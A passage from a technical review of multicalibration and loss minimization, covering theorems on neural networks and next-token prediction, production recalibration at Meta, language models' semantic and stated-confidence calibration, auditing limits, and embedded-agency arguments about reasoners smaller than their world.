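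No predictor of these sizes can pass, whatever its loss, so a different training method would not help. The example concerns juntas and multiaccuracy. Networks might do better, but proving that would require using some property of networks other than their ability to absorb corrections.

A charge for each node avoids the problem. Suppose we choose the size and the parameters together to minimize

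squared loss + αn/(k + 2).

A correction adds k + 2 nodes, which raises the penalty by exactly α. If the chosen network is within ε of the minimum penalized loss, no correction can lower its squared loss by more than α + ε, and it passes every test with tolerance √(α + ε). For k = 100 and α = 0.01, the penalty is about 0.0001 per node. An optimal network never needs more than 10,200 nodes, since the penalty alone would then exceed 1, the largest possible squared loss. Błasiok and colleagues compare the penalty to the resources needed to run a larger network once it is in use.

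### When no adjustment of the outputs lowers the loss

Calibration over the whole population requires less than multicalibration. For any loss whose unique best forecast is the outcome rate, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its predictions lowers its expected loss. If the predictor is calibrated, each prediction v is the best forecast for the cases that receive it. If some v differs from the outcome rate among those cases, replacing v with that rate lowers the loss.

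The predictor may still be far from the best one. For example, a small decision tree is calibrated once the prediction at each leaf minimizes the loss, even if a different tree would forecast much better.

A network of limited size cannot compute every function of its prediction, so Błasiok and colleagues consider only adjustments that replace p with p + η(p), where η has values between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than p does. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected squared loss that such an adjustment can achieve. They measure calibration by the smooth calibration error s, which is the largest value of E[η(p(x))(y − p(x))] over the same functions η.

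Smoothness matters when predictions are close together. Suppose a predictor gives 0.501 to every case with outcome 1 and 0.499 to every case with outcome 0, and the two outcomes are equally common. The ordinary calibration error is about 0.5, even though changing each prediction by 0.001 would make them all 0.5, which is calibrated. The smooth error is about 0.0005, because η can barely change between 0.499 and 0.501. A network would need a sharp jump at 0.5 to use this difference to lower its loss.

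The relation between the two quantities follows from

E[(y − p − η)²] = E[(y − p)²] − 2E[η(y − p)] + E[η²].

The middle term can lower the loss by at most 2s, and the last term cannot lower it, so the gap is at most 2s. Conversely, if η is the function that gives the smooth error, adding sη to the predictions is an audit-and-update correction, so it lowers the loss by at least s². Therefore

s² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2s.

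If no gentle adjustment lowers the squared loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

A network usually computes an unrestricted number t, called a logit, and converts it to the probability 1/(1 + e^(−t)) in its last step. For log loss, Błasiok and colleagues adjust t instead of the probability and prove that the gap is then between 2s² and 4s, for a version of s defined on logits. This explains why logistic regression fails. Its logit must be a straight line in x, while the counterexample requires one that is flat in the middle and steep at the ends.

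A deep network can make such adjustments with a few extra layers. If we minimize squared loss plus λ times a measure of complexity, and a gentle adjustment raises that measure by at most 1, the resulting predictor has a smooth calibration error of at most √λ. With λ = 0.0001, the bound is again 0.01.

In practice, engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters to lower the loss on a small random batch of cases. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this method may be implicitly biased toward simple networks, which would act like the penalty. They also suggest that gradient descent would find any simple adjustment that lowered the loss, but call this speculative. Engineers may also contribute by adding layers as long as this improves the results.

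The gap has to be small on new cases as well as on the training data. A network that memorizes a small training set has almost no loss left to remove there, but its predictions for new cases may be far too confident. Błasiok and colleagues think this is why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated.

### Next-token prediction

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training minimizes the average log loss of the next token given the text so far. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) ask what this guarantees about longer passages. A model with unlimited computation could compute the correct next-token probabilities, which determine the correct distribution over whole documents. But a model with limited computation might predict most tokens well and still produce passages that a simple check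 can identify as artificial.

Their distinguisher examines the text so far and the next k tokens, which come either from the real document or from the model. Its advantage is the difference in acceptance rates, averaged over positions in real documents. The distinguisher does not receive the model's probabilities, so this is OI with no access, where the text so far is the case and the next k tokens are the outcome. Satisfying it does not by itself imply that the model's probabilities are calibrated.

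Suppose a distinguisher accepts passages that contain a grammatical error. If 5% of the model's passages have one, compared with 1% of real passages, the advantage a is 0.04. The correction multiplies the model's probability of each accepted passage by e^(−a), here about 0.96, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. This makes accepted passages slightly less likely and all others slightly more likely.

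Passages that start at neighbouring positions overlap, so the correction cannot treat them all separately. Cao and Vempala divide them into k sets of passages that start k tokens apart, and correct only the set with the largest advantage. For an average passage in that set, the correction gains at least a² from the difference in acceptance rates and loses at most about a²/2 through the rescaling. The set has only one passage for every k tokens, and Cao and Vempala prove that the loss per token falls by at least a²/(4k). With a = 0.04 and k = 10, this bound is 0.00004.

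Cao and Vempala then build the correction into a recurrent neural network, which reads one token at a time and carries its working memory forward. To compute the corrected probability of the next token, the network has to run the old model and the distinguisher on every possible passage of k tokens, starting from the same state each time, and add up the results. To preserve that state, they copy only the working memory, so the memory grows by a fixed amount per round and the network's total size grows with the square of the number of rounds. Copying the whole network would double its size in every round.

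Cao and Vempala's procedure uses this argument without having to find a distinguisher. It trains a network at one size, with limits on its memory and running time, and then trains another at the next size up. If the loss falls by less than ε²/(4k), the procedure stops and returns the smaller network. Otherwise it moves up a size and repeats the comparison. When it stops, no distinguisher within the chosen limits on size and running time can have an advantage greater than ε. If one had a larger advantage, the corrected network would have fit into the next size, and the loss would have fallen by more than ε²/(4k).

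For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.00025 per token. With only two possible tokens, guessing at random has a loss of about 0.69, so the loss can fall by more than the threshold at most about 2,800 times. The procedure picks its starting size at random from ten times that many candidates, so it has at least a 90% chance of stopping after training only two networks.

The final network's size is about (k²/ε⁴)(ℓ + k), where ℓ is the maximum distinguisher size, and does not depend on document length. For k = 10, ε = 0.1 and ℓ = 1,000, it is about a billion nodes, ignoring constants. Cao and Vempala also limit the number of bits each node stores, which rules out small networks that do large computations by using very long numbers.

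The running time is much worse. If τ is the distinguisher's time limit and there are two possible tokens, the bound is

τ · (k2^k)^O(k/ε²).

Each round multiplies the time by about k2^k, because the network runs the previous version on all 2^k passages. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the time grows by a factor of 10,240 in each of roughly 1,000 rounds, or about 10⁴⁰¹⁰ in total. The exponent is proportional to k²/ε², and a realistic vocabulary makes the time even longer.

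Cao and Vempala think such times are unavoidable for some text, like documents that give a large random number followed by its prime factors. As in Fortnow and Vohra's factoring test, checking the factors is easy, but a model that has just produced the number must factor it to continue correctly.

The running time also limits what the theorem implies about ordinary recurrent networks, which take only a few steps per token. The proof needs the corrected network to belong to the next class. If every class allowed only a few steps per token, the corrected network would usually be too slow for the next class, so the lowest loss could stop falling while a distinguisher still succeeded.

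Cao and Vempala give the example of training text made up of mathematical derivations that a small network can check. Minimizing the loss then gives a model whose derivations are correct nearly as often as those in the training text, for up to k tokens after a real prefix. Beyond k tokens, the model is continuing from its own text and the guarantee no longer applies, so k must be large enough to cover the whole continuation.

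A model that is statistically close to the training text also passes, which is simpler to prove. If its loss per token is within δ of the lowest possible for any model, its advantage is at most √(kδ/2). For k = 10 and δ = 0.002, this bound is 0.1. But a model of limited size may be unable to get its loss this low, as the factoring example shows. Cao and Vempala require only that moving to the next model size hardly lowers the loss.

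### From minimizers to gradient descent

These theorems about networks concern the lowest loss at a given size, and gradient descent may not come close to it. In the earlier parity example, the outcome depends on whether the number of 1s in an unknown subset of the 100 features is even. A network with about a hundred nodes can represent this rule and achieve a squared loss of 0.09. But if learning parities with noise is as hard as cryptographers assume, efficient training will in general do hardly better than the constant 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25 and fails the test based on that parity by 0.4.

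This is consistent with the theorem on multicalibration, because the constant predictor's loss is 0.16 above the minimum. With ε = 0.16 and α = 0.01, the guaranteed error is √0.17, or about 0.41. The theorem covers every trained network, but its guarantee depends on how far the network's loss is above the minimum, which nobody knows how to measure for large networks.

Błasiok and colleagues state that their results do not apply to specific algorithms such as stochastic gradient descent, and they warn against concluding that a low loss guarantees fairness. The theorem covers only groups that the features identify, and it does not help in choosing k. But they note that anyone who finds a group with inaccurate predictions has found a way to lower the loss, so a team that cares only about the loss still has a reason to fix those predictions.

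The proofs also minimize the expected loss over the whole population, while training data is finite. Standard bounds can guarantee that the training loss is close to the expected loss if the number of cases is large compared with the number of parameters. Błasiok and colleagues find these bounds too loose to explain how well networks do in practice. The problem is smaller for large language models, because most are trained on each piece of text only once. Each training step then uses new text, so training optimizes the expected loss directly, though it may still stop far from the minimum. Cao and Vempala leave open how much text their result requires.

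Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, address both difficulties for calibration over the whole population. They show that the smooth calibration error on new cases is close to that on the training data if there are enough training cases for the complexity of the hypothesis class. They also bound the training error for gradient descent on two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained. The guarantee covers an actual training method with finite data, though one that uses all the training cases in every step instead of random batches.

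The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the network is wide and that its initial features separate the cases with outcome 1 from those with outcome 0 by a margin γ. The proof shows that the average distance between prediction and outcome becomes small, which makes the calibration error small too. Under the same assumptions, the network classifies nearly every new case correctly. No network can do that when the true chance of rain is 70%, so the theorem does not explain how a network could learn to forecast 70%. In one setting, the network needs about 1/(γ²ε⁴) cases, which is a million when both γ and ε are 0.1.

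Futami and Nitanda do not need a margin for gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time, fitting each to the current errors. But their theorem requires each tree to have at least as many levels as there are features. With 20 features, a tree can have about a million leaves, and their bound requires on the order of 100 million cases for an error of 0.1. They acknowledge that much shallower trees often give well-calibrated predictions in practice.

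*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) starts with a trained predictor and a list of groups, then fits a sum of small decision trees to the remaining errors by minimizing squared loss. Each tree splits the cases once by the original prediction and once by membership in a group. If repeating the procedure would lower the loss by at most δ, the resulting predictor is multicalibrated with an error of at most √δ, plus an allowance for rounding the predictions.

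This condition can fail. In the earlier example, the best sum of single-feature functions predicts 0.3 when a = 0 and 0.7 when a = 1. If the original predictor is the constant 0.5, the first run can produce only that sum. A second run can also split the cases by these two predictions, so it reaches p* and lowers the loss from 0.21 to 0.17. Here δ is 0.04, which guarantees only that the error is at most 0.2.

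Jin and colleagues tested the condition on six tasks with tables, images and text. A second run lowered the loss on new cases by at most 0.0001, which would correspond to an error of 0.01 before rounding. Such a small drop is encouraging but doesn't verify the condition, because the software may not have found the lowest loss. On one task, predicting the type of a skin lesion, the second run raised the loss by about 0.002. On five of the six tasks, the original predictors, trained only to lower their loss, had larger multicalibration errors than the corrected ones.

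Two papers from 2026 provide further guarantees, but for algorithms designed to achieve multicalibration. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) studies a boosting method already used at web scale. After T rounds, the smallest multicalibration error reached on the training data is at most proportional to 1/√T, so guaranteeing a tenth of the error takes a hundred times as many rounds. For log loss, under further conditions on the small predictors that the method adds, the paper also bounds the error on new cases and derives how many rounds to run for a given amount of data. In the experiments, training for too long worsened the results on new cases. Noarov and Roth's method for deterministic predictors is also designed to achieve multicalibration. Neither result covers stochastic gradient descent on a deep network.

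Checking a network after training may also be hard. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) considers algorithms that can examine a class of tests only by requesting the test with the lowest weighted loss on a sample. It shows that estimating the multicalibration error of a given predictor can take more computation than learning a new multicalibrated predictor. An auditor has to assess whichever predictor gradient descent produced, and can't choose one that is guaranteed to be multicalibrated, as a learner can.

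## Measurements of trained classifiers and language models

The theorems on loss minimization don't establish how well a particular network performs after gradient descent on finite data. An auditor can measure this by listing some groups, running the trained predictor on new cases, and comparing predictions with outcomes in each group.

### Correction after training

Hansen, Devic and colleagues carried out the first large study of this kind in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024). They used five tabular datasets, for predicting income, medical visits, mortgage approvals, credit card defaults and responses to bank marketing. They also used two text datasets (online comments and product reviews) and two image datasets (faces and tissue slides). For each dataset they chose 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women, married people over 60, or reviews containing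 the word "book", each making up more than 0.5% of the data.

The models ranged from decision trees to networks with 90 million parameters. Hansen and colleagues compared each trained model with versions corrected by ordinary recalibration, which adjusts predictions without using groups, and by multicalibration algorithms, including the audit-and-update algorithm, which also use the list of groups. Correction usually needs data held out from training, so they varied the share held out. In total, they ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on tabular data and 1,700 times on text and images.

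The main measure was the largest calibration error of any group, calculated after smoothing over nearby predictions. The table gives the results for medical visits. Isotonic regression is an ordinary recalibration method that replaces predictions with outcome rates without reversing their order.

| Model | Error over everyone | Worst group, uncorrected | Worst group, isotonic regression | Worst group, audit-and-update |
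|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.022 | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 |
| Random forest | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 |
| Small neural network | 0.024 | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Decision tree | 0.047 | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 |
| Support vector machine | 0.072 | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.164 | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |

The three models with the lowest overall error also had the lowest worst-group errors, and no correction improved them significantly. Corrections did improve the other three models. For naive Bayes, isotonic regression achieved most of the improvement without using group information.

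The audit-and-update algorithm reached the same error from every starting model, probably because its best setting used all the data for correction and left none for training the model. Its predictions were correct for 83.5% of people, compared with 86.4% for the uncorrected neural network. About 17% of people in this dataset have outcome 1, so predicting outcome 0 for everyone would be correct for about 83%.

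On three of the other tabular datasets, correcting the already calibrated models lowered the worst-group error by at most about 0.01, but on the mortgage approvals dataset it lowered the error by 0.03 to 0.07. The neural network for mortgage approvals had its lowest worst-group error when 40% of the training data was used for correction. Its accuracy was highest when only 10% was used, and about 2% lower at 40%.

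Correction helped more with text and images, where the audit-and-update algorithm lowered the worst-group error in five of six cases. For a network that detects tumours in tissue slides, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression helped in four of the six cases. For a language model that detects toxic comments, it lowered the error from 0.060 to 0.032, while the audit-and-update algorithm lowered it to 0.043. For a network that classifies product reviews, isotonic regression lowered the error from 0.094 to 0.078, while the audit-and-update algorithm lowered it to 0.047, though accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

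Hansen and colleagues conclude that ordinary training makes many models more multicalibrated than researchers had thought. This fits Błasiok and colleagues' theorem that minimizing loss gives multicalibration at most network sizes, but it is weak evidence for the theorem's explanation, because logistic regression did about as well as neural networks on tabular data even though it cannot absorb corrections as a larger network can. Groups defined by one or two recorded features are easy tests, and logistic regression is automatically multiaccurate for the features it uses.

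### Correction in production at Meta

Choosing the groups can be difficult in practice. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, report that many engineers at Meta struggled to say which groups mattered. Their method, MCGrad, needs only a list of features, such as age and country, and searches for the groups itself.

MCGrad uses small decision trees to correct a predictor. The trees can use both the features and the current prediction, so a tree can pick out, for example, young users with predictions above 0.8. MCGrad repeats the correction on the updated predictions until the log loss on held-out cases stops falling. If the first round doesn't lower that loss, MCGrad leaves the original predictor unchanged.

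Seven of the paper's eight authors work at Meta, so the company was largely evaluating its own product. The code and the tests on public data are open, but outsiders cannot check the production results.

The public tests used 11 datasets with between 11,000 and 3.2 million records, and always started from logistic regression. Tax and colleagues measured errors with a metric from *Measuring multi-calibration* (Okati, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025). For each group, the metric finds the range of predictions with the largest total gap between predictions and outcomes, then divides this gap by the standard deviation that chance would produce if the predictions were correct. The overall score is the highest group score. For one large group, a calibrated predictor scores about 1.6 on average.

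The uncorrected models had an average score of 29, which is strong evidence of miscalibration. On a large collection of groups formed by combining features, MCGrad lowered the score by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the audit-and-update algorithm. On the smaller set of groups that Hansen and colleagues had used, the reductions were 54% for MCGrad, 16% for isotonic regression and 36% for the audit-and-update algorithm.

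Tax and colleagues say that their results contradict the earlier finding that isotonic regression is often competitive. Part of the disagreement comes from the metrics, because Hansen and colleagues measured the size of errors, while Tax and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence for an error. That strength grows with the square root of the group's size, so an error of 0.05 might be two standard deviations in one dataset and 20 in a dataset a hundred times larger. For medical visits, the smallest dataset, the uncorrected score was only 3.9, which Tax and colleagues regard as weak evidence. Much of the worst-group error of 0.083 that Hansen and colleagues found for logistic regression on this dataset may therefore be noise.

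The production results cover 147 models that make predictions for live traffic. On one platform, Meta ran randomized tests on 27 models to compare MCGrad with Platt scaling, an ordinary recalibration method that fits a logistic curve to the predictions. The MCGrad version did significantly better for 24 of the 27 models. On another platform, MCGrad lowered the log loss of 88.7% of 120 models, with a median reduction of 1.4%. The median reduction in calibration error over the whole population was 54%.

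The models on the second platform had not been recalibrated before, so a simpler method might have achieved much of that 54%. But about 80% of them also became better at ranking cases with outcome 1 above cases with outcome 0, although the median gain was only 0.17%. Applying the same increasing function to every prediction cannot change their order, so the improved rankings suggest that the original errors depended on the features, which is a failure of multicalibration. This evidence is indirect because Tax and colleagues do not report errors by group for the production models.

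In a later round with 65 models, the calibration error rose by at least 26% for about a tenth of them. Tax and colleagues inspected a sample of models that had deteriorated and mostly found mistakes by engineers, such as using training and test data from different populations.

The earlier convergence theorem for MCGrad guarantees calibration only on average over the tests. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) proves a guarantee for every test in a class, for a general version of the method. The guarantee requires trees that can apply any test in the class to a chosen range of predictions. Once no such correction lowers the loss by more than a small amount, rounding the predictions gives a multicalibrated predictor. Without the rounding, the calibration error at exact predicted values can be large.

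### Calibration over meanings

Language models trained only to predict text, called base models, usually give next-token probabilities that are close to calibrated. But the same correct answer can begin with many different tokens. Asked for the capital of France, a model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so no single token probability measures the model's confidence that the answer is Paris.

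*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measures a language model's confidence by asking it the same question 50 times and grouping answers with the same meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and the same match holds at other confidence levels.

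Training never rewards this kind of calibration directly, so Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation in three steps. The first is a theorem that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if its log loss cannot be reduced by rescaling the probability of every wording of its most likely answer by a factor that depends only on the model's confidence.

For example, suppose a model has 70% confidence on some set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the total probability of its preferred answers to 60%, and raising everything else in proportion, changes the average log loss per question by

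0.6 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.4 ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ −0.023.

The next step relies on the earlier suggestion, still unproved, that training finds any improvement that is easy to learn.

The last step is to determine when these adjustments are easy. To make "Paris" less likely, a model has to change the probabilities of first words such as "It's" and "The". The correct change depends on how likely each beginning is to lead to an answer that means Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make the adjustment if it has access to these probabilities. They therefore predict semantic calibration when a model can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, which doesn't require information about which answer is correct.

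This theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It does not guarantee calibration for models tuned to maximize a reward, since that training does not minimize log loss. It also does not guarantee calibration for step-by-step reasoning, because a model often can't predict its final answer before working through the problem.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with between 0.5 billion and about 70 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. The results mostly followed the predictions:

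| Model | Short answer or sentence | Step-by-step reasoning on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Well calibrated in nearly every evaluation | Underconfident |
| Model tuned to follow instructions | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on school problems, overconfident on harder ones |

The underconfidence arises because a base model's most common answer to a school problem is nearly always right, even when well under 100% of its attempts give it. Among base models that answered directly, calibration did not improve with size or accuracy.

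Nakkiran and colleagues ran two further experiments to examine the causes. The first compared three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model. The base version and a version tuned on example answers, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than a version further tuned on people's preferences between answers. In the second, they trained small add-ons to predict five base models' answer distributions on school mathematics problems from the question alone, for each style of answer. The models tended to be well calibrated where the add-ons predicted these distributions well.

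This is good evidence that the theory identifies the right conditions, but it isn't a fully independent test, because earlier work had already reported versions of all three patterns. The evidence also covers only calibration over each set of questions as a whole, so a model could be calibrated on trivia overall while being overconfident about sport and underconfident about history. Nakkiran and colleagues expect models to be miscalibrated even over a whole dataset if its questions differ enough from the training text, as with questions about common misconceptions.

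### Stated confidence in 2026

Commercial language models usually undergo reward-based tuning, and many reason step by step, so the theory does not predict that they will be calibrated. In most measurements in 2026, researchers asked such models to state their confidence in words or numbers. Nakkiran and colleagues did not study stated confidence, which can differ from the share of repeated answers that agree.

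In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Subtracting the average excess from every stated confidence would therefore make the models even more underconfident on the easiest tasks. If difficulty can be recognized from the question, multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated at each level of difficulty, and these models do not meet that requirement.

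*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer. It scored the models by the squared loss of their stated confidence. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence gives a loss of 0.1875. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Several models with reasonable accuracy had a higher loss than guessing at 25% confidence.

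*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (October 2026) tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions that involve images. All eight were overconfident. Claude Sonnet 5's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, and the largest gap was 59.6 points. Answers given with higher confidence were still generally more accurate, both on MMMU-Pro and on a set of text questions. The study therefore uses confidence only to sort answers into bands, and estimates each band's accuracy by checking a sample of its answers.

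These models fail calibration over whole sets of questions, so they also fail multicalibration for any class of groups that includes the full question set. The failures are in the confidence the models state in their own answers, and do not show whether the underlying token probabilities are miscalibrated.

### Predicting a model's losses

An auditor who doesn't know which groups to check can train a second model to predict where the first will do badly. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) prove that succeeding at this is equivalent to finding a failure of multicalibration, up to a change in the size of the error.

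Every prediction implies an estimate of its own loss. If a prediction p is the true probability of outcome 1, its expected squared loss is p(1 − p), or 0.21 when p is 0.7. The second model, called a loss predictor, takes the case and the prediction as input and is meant to estimate the actual loss more accurately. Its advantage is how much lower its average squared error is than that of the implied estimate.

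The proof starts from the identity

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(y − p).

The left side is the error in the predictor's own loss estimate, and the right side is its prediction error multiplied by 1 − 2p. If the loss predictor changes the estimate by δ, the change can help only if δ correlates with the error being corrected, so the test function δ(1 − 2p) must have a positive weighted error. If the advantage is α, the weighted error is at least α/2. Conversely, if such a test function has a weighted error of β, adding βδ to the loss estimate gives an advantage of at least β², by the same calculation as in the audit-and-update algorithm.

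In the earlier example of a calibrated predictor that is not multicalibrated, the predictor gives 0.3 when a = 0 and 0.7 when a = 1, so it always implies a loss of 0.21. The true probability is 0.5 when b = 0, and 0.1 or 0.9 when b = 1, so the true expected loss is 0.29 when b = 0 and 0.13 when b = 1. A loss predictor that learns these two losses has an advantage of 0.08², or 0.0064. Its corrections are +0.08 and −0.08, and multiplying them by 1 − 2p gives a test function whose weights are all +0.032 or −0.032. With the weights rescaled to +1 and −1, the weighted error is 0.2, which equals the size of the prediction's error in every case.

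Gollakota and colleagues tested the relation on the credit card and bank marketing datasets, with 13 and 15 groups. They trained four kinds of loss predictor for each of six kinds of model. The loss predictors' advantage was larger for models with higher worst-group calibration errors and within the groups where a model was worse calibrated. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated overall, the loss predictors had almost no advantage, even within groups.

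The result also applies to networks with a separate output that estimates their loss. If that output is more accurate than the loss estimate implied by the prediction, the prediction can be improved. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) extends the argument to classifiers that may decline to answer, whose performance depends on identifying their likely mistakes. For a language model, the outcome can be whether its answer is correct, and the prediction can be its stated confidence. If a program forecasts the model's losses better than the estimate implied by the stated confidence, then the stated confidence fails a test based on that program.

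A loss predictor may also succeed because it has more information than the model. A hospital could use doctors' notes to predict the errors of a model that sees only X-rays. The model then fails tests based on the notes, but it may still pass every efficient test on the X-rays.

Failure to predict the losses is weaker evidence. At a prediction of 0.5, the squared loss is 0.25 whatever the outcome, and the weight 1 − 2p is 0. So in the first two-feature example, no loss predictor can have any advantage over the constant prediction 0.5, even though that prediction fails a test by 0.4. Gollakota and colleagues suggest repeating the audit with several losses that have different blind spots.

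### What an audit can establish

A clear error on one group, measured on enough new cases, shows that a predictor is not multicalibrated for any class of groups that includes that group. No list of passed tests can show that a predictor passes every efficient test, as the earlier example with ten features illustrates.

Not every calibration failure matters, because an imperfect model is always miscalibrated on the group of cases it gets wrong, as Hansen and colleagues point out. Requiring calibration on that group could amount to requiring perfect predictions. Multicalibration covers only groups that can be identified beforehand, so auditors have to choose their groups before looking at the outcomes, or confirm any group they discover on new data.

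Small groups are hard to audit because of sampling noise. The medical visits dataset has about 11,000 records, so a group at the 0.5% threshold would contain about 55 people, with fewer in the test data. If 17% of such people have outcome 1, the observed rate in a sample of 55 typically differs from 17% by about 4 percentage points by chance. Detecting an error of 2 points at two standard deviations takes about 2,500 people when the outcome rate is near one half. Getting that many from a group that makes up 0.5% of the population takes a random sample of about 500,000. Checking the group separately at each of ten predicted values could require ten times as many.

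An audit that tests many groups will flag some by chance, even if the predictor is correct. If it tests 1,000 groups and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will flag about 50. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real errors.

Okati and colleagues weight groups by the ratio of signal to noise because they found that their metric was noisy without these weights. The weighting makes serious errors in small groups easier to miss. If every prediction in a group is 0.5 and the true rate is 0.55, the gap is about ten standard deviations for a group of 10,000 people but only one for a group of 100, which is less than a calibrated predictor typically scores on this metric.

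The recorded outcomes for language models can also be wrong, because another model often decides whether an answer is correct. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) notes that repeated grading does not measure all of these mistakes. It also warns that neither a low calibration error nor an audit that finds nothing establishes that a model is safe for high-stakes use. An audit applies only to the population it sampled. Tax and colleagues caution that even MCGrad's check against lowering performance may fail if the population changes after the correction.

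## Arguments over whether the standard suits reasoners inside the world they predict

An audit assumes that the population stays the same and that the forecasts don't influence the outcomes. A reasoner inside the world it predicts can't rely on either assumption. It is also much smaller than that world, which weakens the usual learning guarantees even if it only observes.

### A reasoner smaller than its world

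*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a person playing a video game with a robot acting in the real world. The player can hold the whole game in mind and doesn't need to think about their own brain, because it isn't part of the game. The robot is part of its world, so a fully detailed model of that world would have to include a model of the robot as large as the robot itself, which leaves no room for anything else.

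This is a problem for Bayesian reasoning, which gives each hypothesis a prior probability and shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predict the observations best. If a hypothesis has prior probability π, the reasoner's total log loss exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most ln(1/π), however long the observations continue. For a prior of 1/1,000, the limit is about 6.9. If the hypothesis is true, the reasoner must eventually make nearly the same forecasts as the hypothesis, because the total excess loss is limited.

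Without realizability, the limit still applies to every hypothesis the reasoner considers, but all of them may be poor. Demski and Garrabrant say that probability may then swing between hypotheses forever, forecasts may be uncalibrated, and estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes may be wrong.

Demski illustrates the first two failures with a coin. Suppose a Bayesian believes that the coin lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3 and gives the two even odds at the start, but the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each tail halves them. When heads are ahead by 10, the odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the forecast for the next toss is about 0.67, although the rate of heads is still 0.5.

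The lead of heads over tails keeps returning to zero, so the Bayesian never settles on either hypothesis, but is confident in one of them most of the time. After 10,000 tosses, the forecast has about a 96% chance of being within 0.01 of 1/3 or 2/3.

A simple calibration test detects the error. It gives weight +1 to forecasts above 0.5 and −1 to forecasts below it. The higher forecasts are about 0.17 too high and the lower ones about 0.17 too low, so the average weighted error is about 0.17 in size. The Bayesian's total log loss is still at most ln 2, or about 0.69, above the better hypothesis's. But over a million tosses, always forecasting 0.5 would give a total log loss roughly 59,000 lower than either hypothesis's.

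Adding a third hypothesis of 1/2 would solve the problem for this coin, but the Bayesian would need a set of hypotheses rich enough for any world. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, considers every environment that a computer could simulate. Its loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a limited amount, even if the world isn't computable. However, no computer can run AIXI, so it avoids the problem only by being larger than the worlds it considers. Demski and Garrabrant add that existing proofs that AIXI acts well, as opposed to predicting well, do assume realizability.

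The same difficulty arises in mathematics. No computable set of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough theory. A computable reasoner that starts with a prior over mathematical claims and updates on each new proof therefore has no correct hypothesis to begin with, and its beliefs can swing wildly.

A small reasoner might still have the right hypothesis in a compressed form. Demski and Garrabrant note that it could know the exact laws of physics and the initial state of the universe without being able to work out most of what follows from them. The Bayesian guarantee still wouldn't apply, because the reasoner can't compare a hypothesis with observations without computing what the hypothesis predicts.

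### What passing tests offers instead

Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability don't require a true hypothesis, and the bounds on a predictor's size don't depend on how complex Nature is. The Bayesian with the coin could repair the forecasts without a new theory of the coin by replacing forecasts near 0.67 or 0.33 with the rate of heads that followed such forecasts in the past.

Passing tests also helps with decisions. In the earlier umbrella example, calibrated forecasts implied the right total loss, but the stakes were the same every day. *Practical foundations for probability* (Höltgen, 2024) extends the result to varying stakes, provided the forecasts are calibrated on every set of events with the same stakes. The proof doesn't use true probabilities or imagined repetitions, so it suits a reasoner that lives through only one history.

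Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on each of 100 days, and it rains on 10 of the 80 weekdays and 10 of the 20 weekend days. The forecasts are calibrated over the 100 days. But if getting wet is a loss of 3 on a weekday and 10 on a weekend day, the forecasts imply a total loss of 88 for never carrying an umbrella, and the actual loss is 130. Forecasts calibrated separately on weekdays and weekends would give the right total.

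Höltgen also explains why this guarantee can't cover every possible policy. Over d days there are 2ᵈ ways to choose when to carry an umbrella, and one of them is to carry it on exactly the days when it rains. Comparing all of them by their forecast totals would require perfect forecasts, so a limited reasoner can use the guarantee to compare only a limited number of policies.

### Change, rare events and the choice of tests

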